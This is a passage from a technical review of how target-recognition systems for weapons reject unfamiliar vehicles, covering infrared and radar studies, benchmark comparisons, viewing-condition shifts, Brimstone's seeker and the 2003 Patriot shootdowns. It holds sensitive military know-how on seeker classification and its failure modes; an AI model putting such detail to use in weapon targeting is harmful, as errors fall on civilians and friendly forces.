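Cuellar and colleagues used only the infrared part of DSIAC and shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They kept an ordinary classifier and added a second network, trained on the same known types to output 1 for the correct type and 0 for the others. They then standardised the second network's score for each type, using the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on validation images of that type, and multiplied it by the classifier's probability $P_i$:

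$$S_i=P_i\cdot\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The system outputs the type with the highest $S_i$ if that value reaches a threshold, and "unknown" otherwise. The table compares its AUROC with those of three earlier methods: the strong ordinary classifier recommended by Vaze and colleagues, a method that pulls each type towards a fixed centre, and one that trains on generated confusing images.

| Known types | Unknown types | New method | Strong classifier | Fixed centres | Generated images |
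|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven types, tracked and wheeled | Pickup, sport vehicle, T72, ZSU-23-4 | 90% | 80% | 76% | 56% |
| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 79% | 53% | 67% | 61% |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 87% | 80% | 53% | 45% |

The new method led in all three splits, but its AUROC varied by 11 points, and the strong classifier's varied by 27. Under the bell-curve assumption, at an AUROC of 79%, a threshold that keeps 95% of the tracked vehicles would also accept about 69% of the wheeled ones. The two studies do not show whether the new method is better than the yes/no classifiers, because the comparison did not include them and the studies differ in image size and class splits.

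The larger ResNet-18 classified 83.8% of the known vehicles correctly in the first split, against 82.9% for the smaller network, but its AUROC was 82% instead of 90%. It also had higher accuracy and lower AUROC on CIFAR-10. These results are a small exception to the link that Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones.

The scoring formula, as printed, can also change which type a known vehicle is assigned to. Standardised scores average zero, so many ordinary images of a type get a negative score. Suppose the classifier gives type A 98% and type B 2%, and their standardised scores are −0.5 and −8. The products are −0.49 for A and −0.16 for B, so the formula picks B. Cuellar and colleagues do not discuss this case, and their software may handle it differently. In the third split, their method identified 70% of the known vehicles correctly, against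 80% for the fixed-centre method and 76% for the strong classifier.

For each earlier method, the paper's CIFAR-10 results show the same digits for accuracy and AUROC, such as 78.13% and 0.7813. This looks like a copying error and is a reason for caution about the comparison.

### Other infrared work, ships, aircraft and drones

Other groups had tested rejection on thermal images before Safaei and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of open-set target recognition. *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (Scherreik and Rigling, 2015) used the Comanche infrared images, on which Casasent and Patnaik had tested correlation filters in 2007. Scherreik and Rigling grouped the vehicles into tanks, armoured personnel carriers and wheeled vehicles, and withheld one or more groups from training. One method they tested, the 1-vs-set machine, accepts only images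 that fall between two parallel boundaries, so it can reject a vehicle for being too far from the other types as well as too close to them.

d'Acremont, Baussard and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting unseen targets during inference in infrared imaging*, added detectors to an already trained network and tested them on the DSIAC images under their older name, SENSIAC. One detector draws a boundary around the features of known vehicles. The other, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the feature space is around a new image with how crowded it is around that image's neighbours. Members of the group then studied networks trained on simulated infrared images, in a paper in *Actes de la conférence CAID 2020* (2021), the proceedings of a French defence conference.

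Fewer studies cover ships. Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, noted that little research had applied such methods in maritime settings. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, reused the per-type yes/no classifiers on visible satellite images of ships and found them better than OpenMax at identifying unknown images. Patel also co-authored the DSIAC study, so this does not independently confirm its result.

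The public work closest to an infrared weapon is Westlake's 2021 thesis, *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers*, funded by the missile maker MBDA. Westlake generated 972,000 simulated thermal images of military ships and used them to train a detector. On a cluttered sequence of real infrared images, the detector reached an F-score of 0.945, a measure that combines the share of ships found with the share of detections that were correct. None of the technical chapters is devoted to rejecting ships of an unlisted type.

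*Edge information extraction based open set airplane detection* uses the edges in an image to find likely unlisted aircraft, then trains the detector to treat them as "unknown". The tests used visible and radar images, not infrared. The two drone studies that tested rejection, by Gao and colleagues and by Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, used radio signals and radar echoes. Lenhard and colleagues used thermal images, but with a single class, "drone". In one of their image sets, they treated labelled birds and aircraft as background during training, which is equivalent to putting known confusers in a template library.

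Recent thermal detectors try to recognise more objects instead of rejecting unfamiliar ones. *C3-OWD* (2025) describes conventional visible-thermal detectors as closed-set and introduces one that can look for objects outside a fixed list. *Thermal-Det* (2026) introduces a detector that does this in thermal images by matching image regions to words. It was trained on more than a million photographs converted to look thermal, and it improved average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, by 2 to 4% over existing detectors of this kind. A user could add "tractor" to such a detector's list without retraining it, but these scores measure how well it finds listed objects, not how often it mistakes an unlisted one for a target.

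Radar has a much larger literature. Lee and Kim's overview of detectors for radar images covers nine techniques, and radar groups have also tried outlier exposure, generated unknowns and updates with images from the field. *OSAD* (2024) extended open-set methods to finding aircraft in radar scenes. There appear to have been only about half a dozen public tests of rejecting unknown vehicles in thermal images since 2007. Most used the Comanche or DSIAC images, and researchers have to request DSIAC. Inkawhich averaged 250 random runs for each radar result, while in the thermal studies Safaei and colleagues used three class splits and Cuellar and colleagues chose theirs by hand. Neither thermal study trained on images from outside the known types, so they don't show whether outlier exposure would help on thermal images. The converted photographs used for *Thermal-Det* could supply the outliers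 to test this.

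## What happens to rejection when viewing conditions or data change

Most public tests of rejection change the type of vehicle and keep the conditions almost the same. In the standard MSTAR test, the radar's depression angle changes by only two degrees, and every vehicle stands on flat grassland. A deployed sensor will also image known types at steeper angles and on other ground. Most detectors reduce an image to one score for how familiar it looks, and that score can fall because either the vehicle type or the viewing conditions are unfamiliar.

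### Known vehicles seen from a steeper angle

In the 2023 experiment with a handful of labelled MSTAR images per type, Inkawhich trained the classifier on images taken at 17 degrees, then compared its scores for known types at 15 degrees, known types at 30 degrees and types withheld from training. The known types mostly scored higher than the withheld types at 15 degrees, but about as low at 30 degrees, so no threshold could accept known vehicles at 30 degrees and still reject unknown ones. Inkawhich concluded that this design could not combine good accuracy at both angles with reliable detection of unknown types, and suspected that this trade-off gets worse with fewer training images.

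Inkawhich published the scores as a plot, but a rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC for withheld vehicles is 84%, as it was with 25 examples per type, and known vehicles at 30 degrees score exactly like withheld ones. A threshold that accepts 80% of the known vehicles at 15 degrees then accepts only 29% of the known vehicles at 30 degrees, and 29% of the withheld vehicles. Lowering the threshold to accept 80% of the known vehicles at 30 degrees would also accept 80% of the withheld vehicles.

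Many of the rejected identifications would have been right. In a separate accuracy test at 30 degrees, with four known types and 25 examples of each, Inkawhich's classifier identified 81% of the vehicles correctly.

Larger changes in depression angle reduce accuracy more. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, the newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, using every subset of four depression angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees), and tested them at the angles left out. Each network trained on 230 images per type, however many angles those images covered. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle reached 83% to 89% on new images from that angle.

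Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. In tests at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees reached 71%, while one that split its images between 15 and 30 degrees reached 64%. Adding 60-degree images for most types made the network worse at naming the others. In tests at 60 degrees, the network trained with the partial 60-degree library described earlier correctly named 9.0% of vehicles from the ten types left out of that library. A network trained on all 40 types only at 15 degrees correctly named 22.4% of vehicles at 60 degrees.

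Shaya's networks had no rejection threshold, but the results suggest a rule that doesn't depend on a familiarity score. A radar system can measure its own depression angle, so it could reject every target when that angle is too far from the nearest one in its library. It has no such measurement for a change of vehicle, because the vehicle's identity is what it has to determine.

### Fifty networks and a nearest-neighbour detector

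*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), by Katie Rainey and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, examines whether an alarm from a detector means that the classifier is about to fail. The researchers trained networks on 806 simulated SAMPLE images of ten vehicle types, adding random noise to each image every time a network saw it. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of 1.2 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, but it raised the networks' accuracy on measured images of real vehicles in a validation set from 11–26% to 73–92%.

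The team trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each network, a nearest-neighbour detector compared the features of a new image with those of noisy simulated images like those used in training. The team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of such familiar images. The tests used clean simulated images, measured images from similar angles, and measured images of two of the ten types at about 30 degrees. None contained a new type of vehicle. The team also tested the detector on pure noise and on photographs of household-sized objects, and it flagged all of them.

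The team analysed four networks in detail, chosen to span the range of accuracy. Each range in the table covers those four. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how many correct identifications a system would lose for each wrong one it avoided by rejecting the flagged images.

| Test images | Flagged | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, passed images | Accuracy, flagged images | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
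|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean simulated (1,345) | 48–92% | 91–99% | 83–100% | 92–98% | 11–58 |
| Measured, similar angles (1,345) | 16–32% | 69–87% | 76–92% | 52–78% | 1.1–3.5 |
| Measured, about 30 degrees (114) | 82–96% | 26–81% | 36–100% | 25–80% | 0.3–4.0 |

A detector meant to raise false alarms on 1% of familiar images flagged between half and nearly all of the clean simulated images, even though the networks classified those images almost perfectly. Clean images are far from the noisy images the detector compares them with, but they are no harder to recognise.

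Even among the measured images that its detector passed, the least accurate of the four networks misidentified 24% (223 of 939). At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images (96%) was also the most accurate (81%).

Across all 50 networks, Rainey and colleagues then correlated each network's accuracy on a set of images with the share of those images that its detector passed. The correlation was 0.36 for measured images at similar angles, 0.26 for clean simulated images, 0.02 for measured images at 30 degrees and −0.13 for noisy simulated images. Only the 0.36 was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 13% of the variation in accuracy between networks. The team concluded that the detector was not a good proxy for finding data on which the classifier fails.

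The conclusion holds for comparisons between networks, but an operator has one network and needs to know which of its answers to trust. On measured images at similar angles, each of the four networks was 11 to 24 percentage points less accurate on flagged images than on passed ones, so the detector gave some warning about individual images of real vehicles. It gave almost none on clean simulated images, where one network classified flagged images more accurately than passed ones.

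### Whether a change of conditions should count as unknown

One response to these results is to flag every unfamiliar image, even if the classifier might handle it, because nobody can tell in advance whether it will. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a car whose recognition system was trained on daytime images. At night the objects are the same, but the system's performance probably drops, so a warning is useful. They would prefer a classifier that works in the dark, but they want to detect the change as long as it reduces accuracy. Rainey and colleagues also note that classifiers robust enough to make such warnings unnecessary do not seem to exist yet.

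*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang et al.) argues that a system should not reject an image of a known class just because the image is degraded. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and a system that rejects it wastes whatever ability the classifier has to recognise blurred dogs.

The last column of the table gives the number of correct identifications lost for each wrong one avoided by rejecting the flagged images. For measured images at similar angles, this ratio was 1.1 to 3.5, which is acceptable if attacking the wrong vehicle is at least four times as bad as missing a target. For clean simulated images it was 11 to 58, which is much harder to justify. At 30 degrees, rejection removed more wrong answers than correct ones in two of the four networks.

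An operator cannot work out in the field how many correct answers a detector rejects for each error it catches, because that requires labelled images from the new conditions. The alarm rate does not reveal this ratio. One network's detector flagged 92% of the clean simulated images and rejected 11 correct answers for each error it caught, while another's flagged 88% of the images taken at 30 degrees and rejected one correct answer for every three errors. A seeker that flags nine images in ten over new terrain is also close to useless, and its operators would be tempted to loosen the threshold, which would make it accept more unknown vehicles too.

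Wang and colleagues propose a measure, outlier-aware accuracy, that counts both kinds of mistake:

$$\text{outlier-aware accuracy}=\frac{n_{\text{accepted, named correctly}}+n_{\text{rejected, would have been misnamed}}}{N}.$$

Every rejected image of an unknown type counts as a success, since the classifier could only have misnamed it. A rejected image of a known type counts as a success only if the classifier would have misidentified it. On the measured images at similar angles in the Rainey experiment, the least accurate of the four networks scores 68% with its detector and 69% if it accepts every image. The most accurate network drops from 87% to 69% when it uses its detector. By this measure, both networks do better without the detector at that threshold. But the measure treats a wrong identification and a missed one as equally bad, and few people would weigh them equally for a weapon.

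### What a test on MSTAR can establish

Zhou and colleagues note that accuracy on MSTAR is approaching saturation and that the dataset's limited scale and variety may keep it from reflecting real conditions. It has 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, all at a resolution of 0.3 m, in one radar band and one polarisation. The number of types matters most for rejection. There are only 120 ways to withhold three types out of ten, so the 250 random runs behind each of Inkawhich's figures must have covered most of them. More runs would make the average more precise, but it would still describe the same ten vehicle types.

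The ground around the vehicles is a second weakness. Networks can name most MSTAR vehicles from the ground alone, but that does not show how much they rely on it when the vehicle is visible. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured this with the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. Suppose the correct type's score rises by 6 when only the vehicle is visible, by 2 when only the ground is visible and by 10 when both are. The ground adds 2 if it appears first and 4 if the vehicle is already there. The ground's Shapley value is the average, 3, or 30% of the total.

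Li's team applied this to three regions of each image: the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground. Across eight networks, the ground contributed between 27% and 50% of the score. In the four largest networks, it contributed more than the vehicle. Its share was highest in ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the ground contributed 50% and the vehicle 27%, yet the network identified 98% of the test images correctly. In one small network, the vehicle's contribution was negative for four types, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise raised the score of the correct type.

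One cause is brightness. Engineers express the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings as a signal-to-clutter ratio,

$$\text{SCR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean brightness of the vehicle}}{\text{mean brightness of the ground}},$$

so a vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR, this ratio differs from type to type but is nearly the same in the training and test images of each type, so it helps to identify the vehicle. Although all the sites were flat grassland, the height, density and wetness of the grass can change the radar echo. Li and colleagues rescaled the ground in each image so that the ratios of all types fell at random within the same three-decibel range. The ground's contribution dropped, but the larger networks still relied on its texture, which rescaling leaves intact.

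A network can classify vehicles accurately without the surrounding ground. Shaya trained one on only the central 64 by 64 pixels of each image, which contain the vehicle, and it still reached 98.5% accuracy. A network trained on whole images, however, comes to depend on both the vehicle and the ground. In earlier work that Shaya reviews, Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the images given to a trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Hiding the vehicle instead reduced it to 27%.

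ATRNet-STAR removes some of these limits. It covers five scenes, two radar bands and four depression angles, and three of its 40 target types can be withheld in 9,880 ways. Zhou and colleagues list 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and that the public release holds 97,375 distinct images.

The new set's standard test repeats the old problem. It splits the images at random, so the training set probably contains near copies of many test images. When Shaya removed the vehicles from the images, a network still identified the correct class for 63.3% of the images, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

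The dataset also has a harder test, in which networks train on two simple scenes and then classify vehicles in three cluttered ones. Shaya's network classified 96.8% of held-back images from the training scenes correctly, but only 22.8% of images from the new scenes. Blanking out the surroundings raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background was causing some of the errors. SARATR-X, the network pretrained on radar images, reached only 16.8% on the new scenes. A detector that passed every known vehicle in a new scene would therefore pass mostly misclassified ones, which is a strong reason to reject images from unfamiliar conditions. No published test appears to both withhold vehicle types and change the scene, although the dataset makes one possible.

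### Rankings change on large image collections

Photograph collections are far larger than radar ones, so they show whether results from small tests also hold on larger data. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on four sets of photographs. The smallest, CIFAR-10, has ten types, as MSTAR does, and the largest, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 types and 1.2 million training images. The table gives the AROUC in percent for six detectors added to a network after training. ASH, the only one not described earlier, sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero and computes an energy score from the rest.

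| Detector | CIFAR-10, similar unknowns | ImageNet-1K, similar unknowns | ImageNet-1K, dissimilar unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Raw-score threshold | 87.5 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On unknowns similar to the known classes, nearest neighbours ranked first on CIFAR-10 but fifth on ImageNet-1K, while ASH rose from last to first. The plain softmax threshold stayed within three points of the best detector on both datasets. Lee and Kim found that nearest neighbours work best on MSTAR, but that result also comes from a set of ten types, so it may not hold for a library of several hundred.

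Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about stand-in images, also lost its advantage on larger data. Wang and colleagues found that it raised the average AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network from 94.4% to 98.6%, with the raw score as the detector. At ImageNet scale, ordinary training averaged 82.7% over new types and changed conditions, while outlier exposure averaged 78.9% or 71.5%, depending on which photographs served as outliers. They attributed the CIFAR-10 gain to outliers that resembled the unknowns in that test. The further the outliers were from the test unknowns, the worse the method did, and suitable outliers are hard to find for a large and varied set. Zhang and colleagues also found that outliers help mainly when they resemble the test unknowns.

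Inkawhich's conflict between new views and new types appears at this scale too. Zhang and colleagues added images of known types in changed conditions, such as blurred photographs and artistic renderings, and counted them as known. Accuracy on the known types fell from 76% to 54%. The AUROC of the softmax threshold fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for unknown types similar to the known ones and from 85.2% to 72.3% for dissimilar ones. Most other methods lost more than ten points. A method that first sorts types into broad groups lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

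Training on deliberately altered copies of the known images helped. Combined with a suitable detector, it gave the best AUROC for similar unknowns, 69.7%, which is still lower than the softmax threshold achieves when conditions do not change.

Zhang and colleagues also criticise many earlier studies for tuning a detector's settings on the unknown images used in the final test, as some radar studies did with their thresholds. This inflated the reported results. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark had a related fault, because some of the types used as training outliers reappeared as test unknowns, so a method could simply learn to recognise them. The new version takes its tuning unknowns from types that do not occur in the test. This is fairer, but a weapon designer may not have even a comparable sample of unknowns.

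### Unknown types close to known ones

Every detector in the table did better on dissimilar unknowns than on similar ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that progress on similar unknowns has also been slower. A military classifier mostly needs to handle similar unknowns, such as a lorry or an allied tank that resembles a target.

Using a more accurate network improves rejection less reliably than Vaze and colleagues' results suggested. Wang and colleagues, who include Vaze, found that rejection improved with accuracy on small image sets but worsened with it on large ones. Zhang and colleagues found that two transformers, a newer kind of network, classified 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for an older design, but were not noticeably better at rejection.

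Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, measured how often a system accepted unknown images to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence. These errors may matter most, because an analyst who reviews only uncertain answers would never check them. On a set of bird species, a softmax threshold accepted 16% of all unknown birds but 44% of those with high confidence.

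They then replaced the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, with a stronger one. On photographs of 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10% to 50%. The share of high-confidence unknown aircraft that it accepted also rose, from 48% to 87% with softmax and from 93% to 98% with the energy score.

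The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger. The weaker system identified only one known aircraft in ten, and a system that accepts so little will also accept fewer unknowns. The experiment used default thresholds rather than thresholds chosen to reject equal shares of known aircraft. A softmax threshold applies to the confidence itself, so the result depends heavily on where above 90% the threshold lies. Still, the experiment shows that improving the encoder while keeping a standard threshold can make a system more likely to accept a confident mistake.

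Zhang and colleagues tested the same stronger encoder, DINOv2, on ImageNet, and it improved the AUROC in every case. The two findings are compatible because AUROC averages over all unknown images, while Chen's team counted only those classified with high confidence. A stronger encoder can move most unknowns further from the known types and still place the closest lookalikes well inside them.

Chen and colleagues propose checking the winning type separately instead of trusting one overall score. The image must lie close to training examples of that type and closer to them than to examples of any other. Most of its nearest neighbours must belong to the type, and the type's centre must be clearly nearer than the next one. The method takes the weakest of these results, so a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad one on another. It then combines that result with a measure of how far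 the image departs from the main patterns in the known data. These checks resemble template matching with confuser models, which also requires a close match and compares it with the alternatives.

The table compares it with a softmax threshold and ViM, which also measures departure from the main patterns and is the strongest earlier detector in the comparison. Each method's threshold rejects the same share of known images.

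| Image set | Known images rejected | Softmax: confident unknowns accepted | ViM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| ImageNet, similar unknowns | 24% | 85% | 36% | 34% |

On aircraft, the new method accepts only 7% of the confident unknowns, but it also rejects 70% of the known aircraft. On ImageNet, it still accepts a third of the confident unknowns. Overall, it accepts slightly more unknowns than ViM on both sets, 8.8% against 7.8% for aircraft and 12.7% against 11.6% for ImageNet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no check on fixed features can separate an unknown type from a known one if their features fully overlap. They suggest also training the encoder on difficult lookalikes, but a designer would need images of the right vehicles to do this.

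## What the record of fielded weapons shows

Unlike laboratory studies of matchers and networks, public documents about weapons in service seldom report how many unfamiliar vehicles the system accepted. Most describe the sensor and count the hits, and official inquiries explain fatal mistakes. For example, the British missile Brimstone has a long public record of hits, and the American air defence system Patriot was the subject of official inquiries because it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

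### How Brimstone finds a target

The Brimstone missile entered service with the Royal Air Force in March 2005. A jet can fire it at armoured vehicles that the crew cannot see, and the missile then searches for them with a 94 GHz radar in its nose, which has a wavelength of about 3 mm. Alabaster and Lewis (2005), in *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting*, explain that such short waves allow finer resolution from a smaller radar. They also make the echo more sensitive to small changes in the vehicle, such as an open hatch or tools strapped to the hull.

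*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) describes the missile's use from an RAF squadron's point of view. Before launch, the crew's system gives the missile a target position and the distances at which to start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. During the flight, the radar sweeps the ground ahead, and software detects and classifies objects. Alabaster and Lewis, who worked at Cranfield University and not for the maker, estimated that the seeker could detect a tank from about 2 km. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers that distance in about six seconds, which leaves almost no time for anyone to check its choice.

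The public sources do not explain how Brimstone's software recognises a target. Mulholland mentions "target detection and classification", and Alabaster and Lewis mention many recognition features, but neither source gives the stored signatures or the threshold for a match. They also disagree about the radar. Mulholland describes a continuous signal of changing frequency, while Alabaster and Lewis describe pulses. According to *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, a 2005 paper by Britton, Manchanda and Salmond from the defence research company QinetiQ, all such software at the time compared features measured by the seeker with values that engineers had set in advance, usually while developing the weapon. Brimstone presumably worked this way too.

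It is also uncertain how finely the seeker sorts vehicles. Military image analysts distinguish recognition, which places an object in a group such as tanks, from identification, which names the exact type. Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile*, a history on a British defence website, says the missile can tell a main battle tank from a truck, which is recognition. A seeker capable only of recognition would reject the truck but accept an allied tank. Such groups can be broad. Alabaster and Lewis list the categories used by the Apache helicopter's Longbow radar as tracked vehicles, wheeled vehicles, helicopters, fixed-wing aircraft and air defence units.

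### The limits that users added

The seeker examines only vehicles within the search distances, which limits what it can mistake for a target. If it accepts nothing in the search area, the missile flies on and destroys itself.

A well-chosen area also excludes most vehicles that are not targets, which lowers the share of wrong acceptances even if the seeker is no better at rejection. This benefit depends on the crew knowing what will be in the area when the missile arrives. The protection is lost if a column of refugees enters the area after launch.

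Brimstone can also attack a column, with each missile assigned to a different vehicle in order. Suppose each missile counts the vehicles that its own seeker accepts, and a lorry leads three tanks. If all three seekers reject the lorry, the missiles hit three different tanks. If only the second missile's seeker accepts it, that missile counts the lorry first and the leading tank second, so it attacks a tank that the first missile has already hit. A false acceptance can therefore waste a missile even when the lorry is not hit.

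According to Think Defence, strict rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan meant the RAF needed a small precision weapon that kept a human in control and could also hit buildings and unarmoured targets. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence ordered a version of the missile with a second seeker, which homes in on the reflection of a laser that a person points at the target. It entered service in December 2008. Development cost about £10 million, and converting each missile cost £35,000 to £45,000.

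The laser version of Brimstone kept the radar. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), the maker's data sheet, lists three modes: laser alone for static targets with a weak radar echo, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and radar alone for firing at several targets at once. The RAF first fired the radar-only missile in combat in September 2011, more than six years after it entered service. By then, crews had used the laser version in Afghanistan and Libya.

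### Hits are not rejections

The public figures on Brimstone's performance all count hits. The table collects them.

| Firings | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| RAF evaluation, 2005 | 21 hits from 22 missiles | Mulholland |
| Trials in California, 2005 | 30 hits from 31 missiles | Think Defence |
| Libya, 2011 | Hit rate over 98% | CSIS |
| Trials from a Reaper drone, 2013–14 | 9 hits from 9 missiles | CSIS |
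| Brimstone 2 evaluation, completed 2016 | 10 hits from 11 missiles | CSIS |

These sources are not fully independent. CSIS, a Washington research institute, cites Think Defence for several details and takes its list of Libyan strikes from the British ministry. None of the sources explains why the two counts for 2005 differ.

None of the sources reports a trial in which the missile flew over vehicles it was supposed to ignore. A high hit rate does not show that the seeker can reject such vehicles, because a seeker that accepted every vehicle would also score well on a range that held only targets. If the RAF had instead flown 22 missiles past vehicles of other types and none had attacked, that would show only that the false acceptance rate was below about 13%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 0.2%, the level needed in the earlier example for nine in ten acceptances to be right,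 would take about 1,500 passes without an error. Such a trial is feasible because an aircraft can carry a seeker past vehicles without firing the missile, but all the passes would have to use the kinds of vehicle that the missile will meet.

The Libyan record has a similar gap. In September 2011, two Tornado jets fired 22 radar-guided missiles at armour near Sebha, and public accounts credit them with destroying seven or eight vehicles. Several missiles may have hit the same vehicle, or some may have accepted no target and self-destructed. A missile that correctly rejected every object would look the same in this count as one that missed.

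Alabaster and Lewis gave recognition figures for radar research in general, not for Brimstone. As of 2005, systems regularly identified 80 to 95% of targets correctly in favourable conditions, but did little better than chance in realistic battlefield conditions. The difficulties included clutter, dug-in vehicles, overlapping targets, and differences between two vehicles of the same model.

SIPRI's 2017 survey took its finding about false detections in bad weather and clutter from a 2011 review, so the finding describes weapons and software from at least fifteen years ago. The survey's database also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles, so the finding does not measure Brimstone or its competitors.

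### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its computer compares the object's flight path and other properties with programmed rules for each class of threat. Although Patriot does not match images, it is a signature matcher in the sense relevant here because it acts when a measurement fits a stored description.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the battery fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors.

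One factor was the match criteria, which programmers had based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. This made the criteria "very broad", and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board concluded that they should have been "much tauter" and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The summary gives no numbers, so it does not show how far inside the limits the Tornado was. When a rule consists of permitted ranges, such as a band of speeds, those ranges are both the stored description and the threshold, and here they were too wide. With tighter rules, however, the battery could have failed to recognise a missile that nobody expected Iraq to own.

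A second factor was identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends an aircraft a coded query and expects a coded reply. Patriot counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. A missing reply is weak evidence when friends far outnumber enemies. If the equipment had failed on only 1% of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties, about 410 friendly flights would have sent no reply.

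Human supervision also failed. The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited.

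According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed procedures without negligence. The British minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, cited the wide criteria and the rules of engagement as well as the IFF. The two accounts are compatible, because an IFF reply would have prevented the attack. But only the British account explains why an aircraft that sent no reply would be mistaken for a missile.

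### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders changed the procedure. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone would check the target again before firing any missile. The next month, while this procedure was in place, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, reconstructs how a Patriot launcher came to fire at a false track. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced the track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at a track that the computer has classified as a threat, and the first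 available launcher fired.

Tighter match criteria might not have prevented this shootdown. If interference creates a track that moves like a ballistic missile, even a narrow rule for identifying ballistic missiles will accept it. The immediate failures were in supervision and in a control that both prepared the launcher and released the missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. They were not independent safeguards because they were all checking the same wrong track.

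An earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), shows that the Army had warnings from a series of operational tests, which found that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Later software versions did not fully correct this, and crew training did not cover it. Crews went on believing that the system could not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so they supervised the classifier without knowing its main weakness.

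### Two errors in 41,000 sorties

American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were wrong. The US Defense Science Board (2005) compared this record with about 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot wrongly attacked about one sortie in 20,000, a far lower error rate than any radar matcher or network has achieved in a published test. Nearly one engagement in five was still wrong because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. Halving the error rate would have left one engagement in ten wrong.

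Many sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the error rate per aircraft that Patriot assessed was higher than the rate per sortie. The rate per radar observation was lower, since its radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even with these limits, the per-sortie rate is the best public measurement of how a rule-based weapon behaves when friends far outnumber enemies.

The Board blamed poor IFF, weak links between air defence systems and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. In its public summary, it recommended more operator control but not better classification rules. The full report remains secret.

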